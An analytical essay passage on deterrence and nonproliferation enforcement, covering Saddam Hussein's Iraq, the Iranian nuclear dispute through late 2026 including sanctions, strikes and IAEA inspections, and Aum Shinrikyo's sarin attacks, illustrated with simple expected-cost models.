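In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush said, "Trusting in the sanity and restraint of Saddam Hussein is not a strategy". His administration had argued since the previous summer that deterrence might fail against "unbalanced dictators" with weapons of mass destruction, who could also secretly pass them to terrorists. It called its remedy pre-emption, although much of what it described was preventive force. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised his government in March 2003 that international law did not recognise a doctrine of pre-emption that went beyond responding to imminent attacks. The two governments based their legal case for the invasion mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions.

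Pollack made a more careful case in *The Threatening Storm* (2002). He called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal", meaning that Saddam took enormous risks because he misjudged how others would respond. Saddam had attacked Iran believing it would collapse, and Kuwait believing the United States would accept the invasion. Pollack thought that if Saddam had a nuclear weapon, he might conclude that nobody would dare to stop him next time.

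The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt replied in *An Unnecessary War* (2003) that Saddam had attacked Iran and Kuwait when he felt threatened and had reason to think his victim was weak and isolated. He had used gas only on people who could not retaliate in kind, and not on American or Israeli targets in 1991. They concluded that the United States could deter him even if he acquired a nuclear weapon, and that he would not give one to terrorists, since he could never be sure the Americans wouldn't trace it back to him.

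Invented figures can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose that Kuwait was worth 100 to Saddam and that he would lose 400 if he were driven out by force. In July 1990 he put the chance of this at 0.1, so he expected to lose 40 and invaded. The real chance was perhaps 0.9. Had he known that, he would have expected to lose 360 and would not have invaded. Someone indifferent to losses would have invaded at either probability.

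The crisis of October 1994 comes close to a test of deterrence. Saddam again moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait, and the United States rushed troops and aircraft to the region. He pulled back within days, and the following month Iraq formally recognised Kuwait's border. The most obvious difference from 1990 was that he now had good reason to believe the Americans would fight. He gave way again under the threat of American force in 2002, when he readmitted inspectors.

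This evidence favours Mearsheimer and Walt on whether Saddam responded to penalties, but Pollack was right that his judgement was poor. Woods and his colleagues found that Saddam expected France and Russia to prevent an invasion in 2003, and thought that if the Americans came anyway they would stop short of Baghdad. His officials were afraid to tell him bad news. Even during the invasion, he worried so much about an uprising that he kept bridges intact to move troops against it, and American troops used them.

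Clearer warnings can correct some errors of this kind, as they probably did in 1994, but they work less well on a ruler who punishes the people who bring them. An enforcer facing such a ruler would need to make its threat visible on the ground rather than rely on letters or ambassadors.

Captured records also partly support fears of an Iraqi bomb. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki describe private meetings from the late 1970s in which Saddam said that a nuclear weapon would cancel out Israel's own and allow Arab armies to fight a long conventional war to recover lost territory. The plan was dangerous, but it relied on deterrence. Saddam expected Israel to hold back for fear of nuclear retaliation, and he apparently did not intend to use the weapon first.

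Whether the United States could have restrained a nuclear-armed Saddam remains uncertain, because it never had to try. By 2003, sanctions, inspections and the threat of force had already left him without the banned weapons, though neither side in the American debate knew it. Treating him as impossible to deter gave the United States no reason to offer him any assurance. Two days before the invasion began, Bush demanded in his final ultimatum that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq within 48 hours, so disarming could no longer prevent an attack.

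## Iran from 2002 to 2026: diplomacy, sanctions and then force

Between 2002 and 2026, other governments took every step of the enforcement sequence against Iran's nuclear programme. They negotiated, imposed sanctions and sabotaged its machinery. They reached an agreement with Iran in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026. Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and denies wanting a bomb. Most of the dispute has been about enriching uranium, which the treaty allows under inspection.

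The enrichment level, the percentage of uranium-235 in the uranium, gives a rough measure of how Iran responded to each step. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest are the heavier uranium-238. Centrifuges separate the two by spinning uranium gas at high speed. If no uranium-235 were lost, a plant would have to remove about 825 of the heavier atoms to reach 4 per cent, a typical level for power stations. Removing another 140 gives 20 per cent, and another 23 gives 60 per cent. Removing only about four more gives 90 per cent, the usual level for weapons. A country with uranium at 60 per cent has therefore done nearly all the enrichment needed to reach that level.

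### The secret sites and the European talks

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had imported uranium and experimented with enrichment without telling them. In September 2003 the agency's Board asked Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it until the end of October to explain itself. Iran risked referral to the UN Security Council if it did not comply, and American troops had recently overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq.

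Britain, France and Germany offered Iran a diplomatic settlement, and in October 2003 it agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections under an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also halted a secret weapons programme in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure, and that its decisions were "guided by a cost-benefit approach".

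Iran regarded the suspension as temporary, while the Europeans wanted it to last. In August 2005 they offered trade, reactor fuel and political cooperation if Iran gave up making its own fuel. Iran rejected the offer and restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium ore concentrate into gas for centrifuges. Iran probably most wanted a promise that the United States would not attack it, which the Europeans could not give.

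### Referral and sanctions

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and voted to report it to the Security Council in February 2006, as NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026) recounts. (Carlson's list dates the finding to 2006, the year of the referral.) Iran responded by ending the wider inspections and announced in April that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent.

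The UN Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment. When Iran refused, the Council banned sensitive nuclear exports to it and froze some assets that December, then added restrictions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for all of these measures, but only after weakening them. Iran kept installing centrifuges. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor.

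The United States had traded little with Iran since the 1979 revolution, so it had few commercial ties left to cut and threatened other countries' companies instead. From 2012 a foreign bank that handled Iran's oil payments risked losing access to the American financial system, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, but by 2013 the country had about 19,000 centrifuges, up from a few hundred in 2006.

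Sanctions had failed to stop enrichment, but they had given Iran a strong reason to bargain, an effect that centrifuge counts could not measure.

### Stuxnet and the Israeli red line

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had infected the equipment controlling the centrifuges at Natanz. It changed the speed of the machines until they broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges had failed. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had made the worm, but neither government has admitted it.

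Stuxnet was an attempt at physical prevention. It could not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, because it came with no demand and its makers apparently wanted the Iranians to blame faulty parts. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, openly threatened Iran at the United Nations. He held up a drawing of a bomb and drew a red line at the point where Iran would have enough 20 per cent enriched uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment. Analysts put this amount at about 240 kg of uranium gas. Iran kept adding centrifuges but stayed below the line by turning part of its 20 per cent gas into reactor fuel material. It may also have had technical reasons for doing this, but its behaviour is consistent with a government that feared an attack and knew exactly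 what would trigger one.

### The agreement of 2015

American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman, and the Obama administration accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Under an interim deal in November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded the full agreement in July 2015.

Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas for 15 years. It shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, removed two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. American officials estimated that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other parties lifted most of the sanctions over its nuclear programme.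 Critics objected that the limits would expire and that Iran could keep building missiles.

The negotiators also made sure that Russia and China could not protect Iran by vetoing sanctions. If any party other than Iran formally complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This "snapback" raised p, the expected chance of punishment for a violation.

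Iran had no comparable protection against being punished while it complied. The Senate would have rejected the agreement as a treaty, so Obama did not submit it as one, and a later president could therefore withdraw at will.

### American withdrawal and the rise to 60 per cent

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands, including that Iran end all enrichment, stop developing missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, withdraw its forces from Syria and stop supporting armed groups. American sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports from more than two million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand.

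Iran kept to the limits for another year, while European governments tried and failed to protect its trade. It then exceeded the limits in stages, announcing each step and saying it would reverse them all if the sanctions ended. It enriched uranium above 3.67 per cent in July 2019 and returned to 20 per cent in January 2021. In February 2021 it ended the wider inspections, and since then the IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

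The withdrawal raised q, the expected chance of punishment despite compliance, almost to certainty. American sanctions no longer gave Iran any reason to keep to the limits, while each step past them gave it something to bargain with. Supporters of the withdrawal point out that Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent only after President Biden had taken office and Iranian oil sales to China were recovering, which suggests that it was responding to weaker enforcement. But Iran's stock of this uranium grew fastest after Trump returned to office and tightened the sanctions again. IAEA reports put it at about 275 kg in February 2025 and 441 kg four months later.

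### The strikes of June 2025

In the spring of 2025 Trump offered Iran talks, set a deadline of about two months and threatened to bomb the country if the talks failed. His negotiators eventually demanded that Iran end all enrichment, and Iran refused. American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days later.

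The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) reports that the attacks affected seven declared facilities that held nuclear material. The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20 per cent and 440.9 kg to up to 60 per cent. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

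At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kg, so the stock would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

The agency and Western governments believe most of this material survived (Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). More than 200 kg of it is thought to be at a single site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iranian officials have said they stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

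Before the attacks, inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The IAEA withdrew them for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure in late August 2025. They had offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran agreed with the IAEA on procedures for inspecting all its declared sites, including the bombed ones. The three governments thought this was not enough, and the old UN sanctions returned on 28 September. As the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports, Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the NPT, but his government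 said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. Iran formally ended the arrangement on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution demanding information about the country's uranium.

Snapback had worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China objected but could not stop it. But the threat of UN sanctions was weak by then, because American sanctions already caused most of the economic damage and Iran had suffered the bombing that UN sanctions were supposed to make unnecessary.

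The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 27 February 2026, reports that Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged nuclear facility except a power station in early construction, which held no nuclear material. Iran had given them no access to any bombed site. This distinction suggests that it was not simply using the attacks as an excuse to end inspections, although the bombed sites were also where it had the most to hide.

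### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present as an adviser. Technical discussions were to follow in Vienna the next week, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

This time their aims went well beyond the nuclear programme. Trump said he wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, keep the country from getting a nuclear weapon and end the power of the armed groups it supported. In January, when Iranian forces were killing protesters, he had urged the protesters to take over and promised them help. Israeli aircraft attacked much of the political leadership.

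Accounts differ on how much of the nuclear programme the attackers hit. Hürriyet Daily News reports that attackers hit nuclear facilities again during the war. The IAEA's June 2026 report lists more limited damage. At Natanz, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant and to other buildings with no nuclear role. At Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, an attack damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Attackers also severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab, near Arak, which the agency does not class as a nuclear facility. These findings come from satellite images, which could miss damage underground.

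A ceasefire followed in April. On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one method. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, describes the memorandum this way in its account of the agency's report of 13 November 2026. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. It had broken down over control of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

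### The second referral

The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the Board put off reporting its June 2025 finding to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course. The Board held back again in September and November 2025 and in March 2026. Its resolution of 10 June 2026, passed by 21 votes to 3 and published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), called on Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material and sites and to give inspectors all the access they needed to check it. When Iran did not comply, the Board referred it to the Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against.

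In this second round, the referral to the Security Council came after harsher steps. Bombers had destroyed Iran's main enrichment plants fifteen months earlier, and the referral threatened Iran with a debate in a Council where Russia and China could veto any new measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility", in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The American ambassador to the IAEA, quoted by Davenport and Rostampour (2026) in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, said it was necessary to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". The vote did not change Iran's calculation, but other governments may well notice if a member can ignore inspectors without even a referral.

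In early December 2026 Iran was still admitting inspectors only to Bushehr. The IAEA could not say where the 440.9 kg was or how much of it remained. It did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant held any uranium. The American navy was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back 163 ships. Iran said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its attacks, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

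### Why Iran keeps the inspectors out

Iran says it cannot carry out normal inspections because Israel and the United States attacked sites that were under inspection and may do so again. In a letter of 2 February 2026, which the IAEA quotes, Iran wrote that "the elimination of such threats would create the necessary conditions for further cooperation". The war began less than four weeks later. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, Iran complained in another letter, on 3 November, of continued American threats against its nuclear facilities and said inspections would not resume until "the root causes of the present situation are addressed".

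The compliance condition, (p − q) × C > B, shows why this could be more than an excuse. Suppose Iran values keeping its remaining uranium out of sight at 50 (B) and puts the harm from another bombing campaign at 200 (C). Suppose also that before June 2025 it thought the chance of being bombed was 0.5 if it shut inspectors out (p) and 0.1 if it admitted them (q). Refusing would then have added (0.5 − 0.1) × 200 = 80 to its expected harm, more than the 50 it would have gained, so it let them in.

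After Israel bombed inspected sites in the middle of negotiations, Iran might put the chance of being attacked even if it cooperates at 0.4. Cooperating would then reduce its expected damage by only (0.5 − 0.4) × 200 = 20, less than the 50 needed for it to admit inspectors, so it shuts them out. Threatening a campaign twice as destructive would raise the reduction only to 40, which is still too little. If a believable promise lowered the chance of an attack on a cooperative Iran to 0.2, the reduction would be 60, and Iran would admit the inspectors again without a heavier threat.

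Inspection could even increase the danger, since a report saying where the uranium is would help anyone who wanted to bomb it.

Grossi replied to the February letter that a member cannot make its cooperation depend on the removal of "perceived threats". Western governments added that there was no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away, as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) records. Their legal argument is good, because if one government could suspend inspections when it felt threatened, others could too. But Iran's legal duty to cooperate does not make cooperation any safer for Iran.

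A stronger reply is that Iran was not complying in June 2025. The Board had just said so, and Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the level its power stations could use. The attack therefore showed that violators could be bombed, and should have raised p more than q. This is a reasonable argument, but the plants Israel bombed were mostly ones that Iran had declared and inspectors were visiting, while the Board's complaint concerned undeclared places. The American withdrawal in 2018 is clearer evidence for Iran's side, because the IAEA had confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement.

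The timing of both attacks made assurance even harder. Pezeshkian said in December 2026 that Iran had never left the negotiating table and "it was the other side that breached its commitments whenever negotiations were underway", according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280*. An American promise would also have to cover Israel. The Associated Press reported that Netanyahu had nearly ordered new strikes that autumn but held off when the United States would not support him. His office denied it. If the report is right, the United States can restrain Israel, but Iran would have to trust it to do so every time.

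### The case for force

Supporters of the strikes can point out that physical prevention does not depend on what Iran believes. In the first half of 2025, Iran was adding about 40 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to its stockpile each month. By its own account it has enriched no uranium since, and no published evidence shows that it has rebuilt an enrichment plant. Diplomacy and sanctions had stopped enrichment completely only once, during the suspension that ended in 2006. The bombing also damaged the plants Iran could have used to turn enriched uranium into metal for a weapon.

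The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued in November 2026 that Iran's economic pain was so great that no more military action was needed. He said it did not matter whether a lack of money or a lack of equipment kept Iran from having a bomb.

This is a serious argument, and Iran certainly has less capacity to enrich than it had before the war, but outsiders no longer know what remains. Inspectors had checked 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg before the bombing, and now they can account for none of it. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles moving regularly near the tunnel entrance at Isfahan and work at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not tell what the activity was for. It has also been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since 2021. A small hidden plant could enrich the stockpile from 60 to 90 per cent, because little further separation is needed.

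The lack of visible rebuilding is therefore weaker evidence that Iran has stopped than it would be in a country open to inspectors. Iraq's secret programme after Osirak also went largely unseen until Iraq lost a war. Iran may be rebuilding in secret, or it may have decided that rebuilding is too dangerous while American and Israeli aircraft can return at any time. In the second case, the strikes have deterred Iran as well as disarmed it.

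### Were the attacks lawful?

Israel justified its June 2025 attack as self-defence against a nuclear threat to its existence. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning that it was helping Israel exercise its right to defend itself. Under the *Caroline* standard, both had to show that an attack was imminent and that no peaceful option remained.

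Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, examined this claim in *Is Israel's Use of Force Against Iran Justified by Self-Defence?* (2025). He assumed for the sake of argument a broad view of imminence, under which a state may act at its last opportunity to stop an attack. Even then, he argued, Israel's use of force would be lawful only if Iran had decided to attack it with a nuclear weapon, and there was no public evidence that Iran had decided even to build one. He concluded that the Israeli attack was almost certainly illegal.

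Two Israeli law professors, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, argued that the attack might instead be a new stage of a war already under way. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and it armed groups fighting Israel. A country already at war does not have to justify each new operation as a response to an imminent attack. The argument's weakness is that Iran and Israel had not exchanged direct fire for almost eight months. If a war legally continues through gaps that long, either side could attack whenever it liked and call it self-defence.

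American and Israeli officials called the attack of February 2026 pre-emptive. Trump said he thought Iran was going to attack first. Rubio said instead that Israel was about to attack Iran, and that Iran would then have retaliated against American bases. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed, said he had seen no evidence that Iran was planning a pre-emptive strike.

Rubio's version is hard to fit into any doctrine of self-defence, because the danger he described would have come from Israel, an ally that the United States could have tried to stop from starting a war. The talks planned for Vienna also make it hard to argue that there was no time for peaceful means. Supporters can again say that the war of 2025 had never really ended, or that Iran was defying binding UN resolutions. But the Security Council had adopted the sanctions in those resolutions under Article 41 of the Charter,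 which covers only measures short of force, so they did not authorise bombing.

### The "martyr state" claim

Some supporters of force argue that Iran cannot be deterred because its clerical leaders would welcome martyrdom. Netanyahu has called the government a "messianic apocalyptic cult". The historian Bernard Lewis wrote in August 2006 that, for people with the mindset of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, the prospect of mutual destruction was "not a constraint; it is an inducement". He suggested that Iran might be planning something cataclysmic for 22 August, a date with religious significance that year. On that day, Iran replied in writing to an international offer on its nuclear programme and proposed serious talks.

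People who make this argument also cite the war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iran sent young volunteers across minefields and promised them paradise. Shia Muslims revere martyrs, and Ahmadinejad often spoke of the return of the Hidden Imam, the messianic figure most Shia expect.

In *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009), the American security analyst Andrew Grotto examined these claims and found that they were backed by little evidence and tended to rely on the same few sources. He argued that no government has ever willingly followed a policy that it knew would lead to its own destruction, so anyone who says Iran would be the exception needs very good evidence. History alone cannot settle the matter, since a government could always be the first. But Grotto is right to ask for more than speeches, and a commander's willingness to send others to die for a victory does not show that he wants his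 own state to perish.

Iran's conduct in that war fits Grotto's view. In 1988, with the army losing ground and the economy exhausted, Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's first supreme leader, accepted a ceasefire, a decision he compared to drinking poison. Earlier that year, he had ruled that preserving the Islamic state took priority even over prayer and pilgrimage.

His successors have bargained over the nuclear programme for more than two decades. They suspended enrichment in 2003 when they feared the United States, stayed below Netanyahu's red line, and exported most of their uranium when the other powers offered to lift sanctions. A government seeking martyrdom could have responded to the American bombing of June 2025 by starting a wider war. Iran's leaders instead fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, with enough warning that nobody was killed, and accepted a ceasefire the next day.

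The war of 2026 shows that Iran's leaders will also accept heavy losses. The American military said in November that its blockade had prevented more than $30 billion in Iranian oil exports, yet Iran has kept the strait closed. But it has set conditions for reopening the strait and still says it is ready for talks, as a government does when it is holding out for better terms. This record is a less reliable guide to the future than it was before the war, because Israel has attacked so many of the leaders whose decisions it reflects. It also covers only leaders without a nuclear weapon, who might take greater risks if they had one.

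## Aum Shinrikyo: a group that threats did not reach

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, prepared for the end of the world and tried to hasten it, unlike Iran's leaders, who kept bargaining while their critics called them apocalyptic. On 27 June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 200. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital, though probably only a few hundred had serious injuries.

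*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of the weapons programmes. It draws on interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. These men had already been convicted, so they had less reason to lie than most defendants. But they were recalling events from fifteen years earlier, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk.

### Beliefs, recruits and money

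The sect's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and later called himself Shoko Asahara. He taught that a catastrophe was coming and that 30,000 enlightened followers could prevent it. By the end of 1988 just 117 people had taken monastic vows, and he had begun to promise rescue only to the sect's members.

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. He had decided that a defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with his plans for destruction. All of them lost. Asahara won 1,783 of about half a million votes, and he concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving.

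Followers who moved into the communes gave the sect everything they owned, and newcomers paid thousands of dollars to drink a little of Asahara's blood. The sect could therefore spend about $7 million on the election and later an estimated $30 million on a chemical plant. At its height it had 10,000 members in Japan and 30,000 in Russia, according to CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*. Asahara's inner circle included a chemist, a virologist, a doctor and a physicist who had left a research job at a steel company.

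He also gave them a religious reason to kill. Under his doctrine of *poa*, an enlightened person could kill someone whose misdeeds would otherwise lead to hell, because the victim would then have a better rebirth.

### What punishment could have changed

In September 1988 a follower drowned during training. The sect was about to seek legal status as a religious corporation, which would bring tax advantages and some protection from the state, so Asahara's aides secretly burned the body. A few months later they strangled a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave. Tokyo's government at first refused the application because parents had complained about the sect. Aum's members harassed officials and threatened to sue the governor, and the government approved the application in August 1989.

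A serious investigation would probably have had its best chance of deterring the sect at this point. Asahara wanted official recognition, and most of his followers had done nothing they could not risk confessing.

In November 1989 six of Asahara's men murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Someone found an Aum badge in the flat, but the police did not call on the sect until sixteen days after the murders, by which time Asahara and several of the killers were in Germany. Asahara had already gathered the killers to hear an aide read out the criminal law, under which the penalty for their crime was death.

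Danzig and colleagues report that the men understood the message. The death penalty, meant to deter murder, now gave them a reason to stay together and keep quiet. It also did little to deter further killings, since they already faced execution and had little more to lose. An offer of leniency might have worked better. One of the killers, Kazuaki Okazaki, ran off with $1.5 million of the sect's money and then demanded part of it in return for his silence, so he might also have been willing to testify in return for a lighter sentence.

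By 1993 the sect was making sarin, which Japanese law did not prohibit. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty was not yet in force. The police could act only on a specific crime such as a killing or a kidnapping, so people who made nerve agent risked no penalty for making it.

The sect attacked Matsumoto because Asahara expected to lose a court case there and wanted to kill the judges. The judges survived, and the police suspected a local man who had weedkiller at home. That November, investigators found traces of sarin production in soil near the sect's plant. The Los Angeles Times (2001) wrote that most of the clues had been plainly visible to the authorities.

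Danzig and colleagues found no instance in which fear of punishment weakened the sect's commitment to these weapons. Its leaders may have been indifferent to punishment, but they had also committed murder for years without being punished, so p in the compliance condition was close to zero for most of this time. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how they would have responded to police they had reason to fear.

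### The leader, his followers and their suppliers

Asahara would have been hard to deter even with better policing. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) reports that he hoped to start a war between Japan and the United States and bring down the Japanese government. He accepted catastrophe because he expected to survive it and rule afterwards. He plainly cared what happened to himself and his followers, since he summoned them to a seminar on a distant southern island when the sect planned to spread a toxin around Tokyo in 1990. But he treated opposition as proof of a conspiracy against him, so he might have taken a threat from the state only as confirmation of his prophecy.

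His followers had more ordinary attachments. Many who left the communes to campaign in 1990 quit the group and went home after a few weeks of mixing with outsiders. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor who took part in the Sakamoto murders, became depressed afterwards. Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told his interviewers that this had built up his trust in Asahara.

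The sect also threatened its members. Those who disobeyed could expect confinement, torture or death, which were more immediate and more certain than anything the police might do. To counter these threats, the state would have had to protect members who wanted to leave as well as threaten those who stayed.

Some members also did not know what they were helping to do, so the threat of punishment for making weapons could not deter them. The chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, said he had first believed that he was preparing to defend the sect against a gas attack, and that he had ordered his equipment openly for that reason. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but about a hundred people worked on the plant, and the leaders hid at least part of what they were doing from most members.

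The sect bought its chemicals through front companies and rented some equipment from a well-known Japanese firm. The threat of punishment would probably have worked best on these suppliers, which had customers and reputations to lose and no intention of hurting anyone. If the law had required them to check their buyers, and had fined or prosecuted them when they didn't, they would have had good reason to ask why a religious group needed these goods.

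### The raid and the subway attack

On 1 January 1995 the Japanese press reported the traces of sarin near the plant. Asahara's aides expected a raid, so they destroyed their stock of sarin and put a statue of the Buddha at the plant's entrance. Then a fingerprint linked a member of the sect to a kidnapping, and the police planned a raid for 22 March. The sect learned of the plan, and on 18 March its leaders decided to attack trains running near police headquarters at the time officers would be arriving for work.

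Aum probably wanted to cause chaos and prevent the raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Danzig and colleagues think Aum also hoped to make Asahara's prophecy come true and create an opening to seize power. Aum could have had all of these motives, but the timing is hard to explain without the raid.

Waiting would not have saved the leaders, because the police were coming anyway and a search could expose murders that carried the death penalty. Their chance of being punished if they complied (q) had risen almost to their chance of being punished if they attacked (p). An attack might also delay the arrests, so someone who weighed the consequences carefully could also have chosen to attack. The attack is therefore poor evidence that the leaders ignored consequences. It is also weak evidence that the police could have deterred them, because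 even a fanatic who would gladly die for his mission does not want to be arrested before completing it.

The police raided the sect on 22 March as planned. Their preparations had helped provoke the attack, but police pressure had also weakened it, because the sect had thrown away its best sarin in January and had to make a poorer batch in a hurry. Danzig and colleagues judge that the older stock could have killed many more people. A police force facing such a group has good reason to keep its plans secret and seize the weapons before the group learns of the raid.

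### Can anyone deter terrorists?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government declared in its security strategy that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) lists the three usual reasons for this view: terrorists are irrational, they want their goals so badly that they will die for them, and they have no "return address" against which a state can retaliate.

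On the first point, they replied that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that serve those goals, and that some have cooperated with governments whose beliefs they oppose.

Trager and Zagorcheva answer the second point by arguing that a large attack needs financiers, suppliers and organisers, who may be less committed than the person carrying the bomb. States can also threaten these helpers early, when the plot may still fail. Take a financier who values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 60 if the police caught him. At the outset the plot has a 0.1 chance of success, so his expected gain is 10. A 0.2 chance of getting caught gives him an expected loss of 12, which is enough to put him off. On the eve of the attack the chance of success is 0.8 and his expected gain is 80, so even certain arrest would not stop him. But Trager and Zagorcheva concede that plots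 are hardest to detect in their early stages.

Fighters who are willing to die may still fear that their cause will fail. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the Philippines that cared most about its own region. The American and Philippine governments conceded some of its aims and threatened to withdraw these concessions if it helped al-Qaeda. This approach also partly answers the third objection, because a state can damage a group's political prospects without knowing where its members are. But attacking every group at once gives the groups a reason to help each other.

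The approach requires some outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that deterrence is impossible when the two sides' preferences are exactly opposed. The National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism* is more cautious about the approach. Its panel thought it would be irresponsible to list things terrorists value and threats to destroy them.

Trager and Zagorcheva's argument fits Aum only in part. In 1989 the sect wanted legal status and seats in parliament, which a democratic state could grant or refuse. By 1995 Asahara wanted to overthrow that state, which left little to bargain over. The sect also raised its own money, and its leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, so it had few of the half-hearted outside helpers that the argument depends on.

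Every biological attack Aum Shinrikyo attempted failed, but Bleek concluded in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade the group. Its leaders blamed the wind or the spraying equipment and tried again. They seem to have lowered their estimate of success slowly, if at all, so deterrence by denial had little chance of working.

### Tracing a weapon to its supplier

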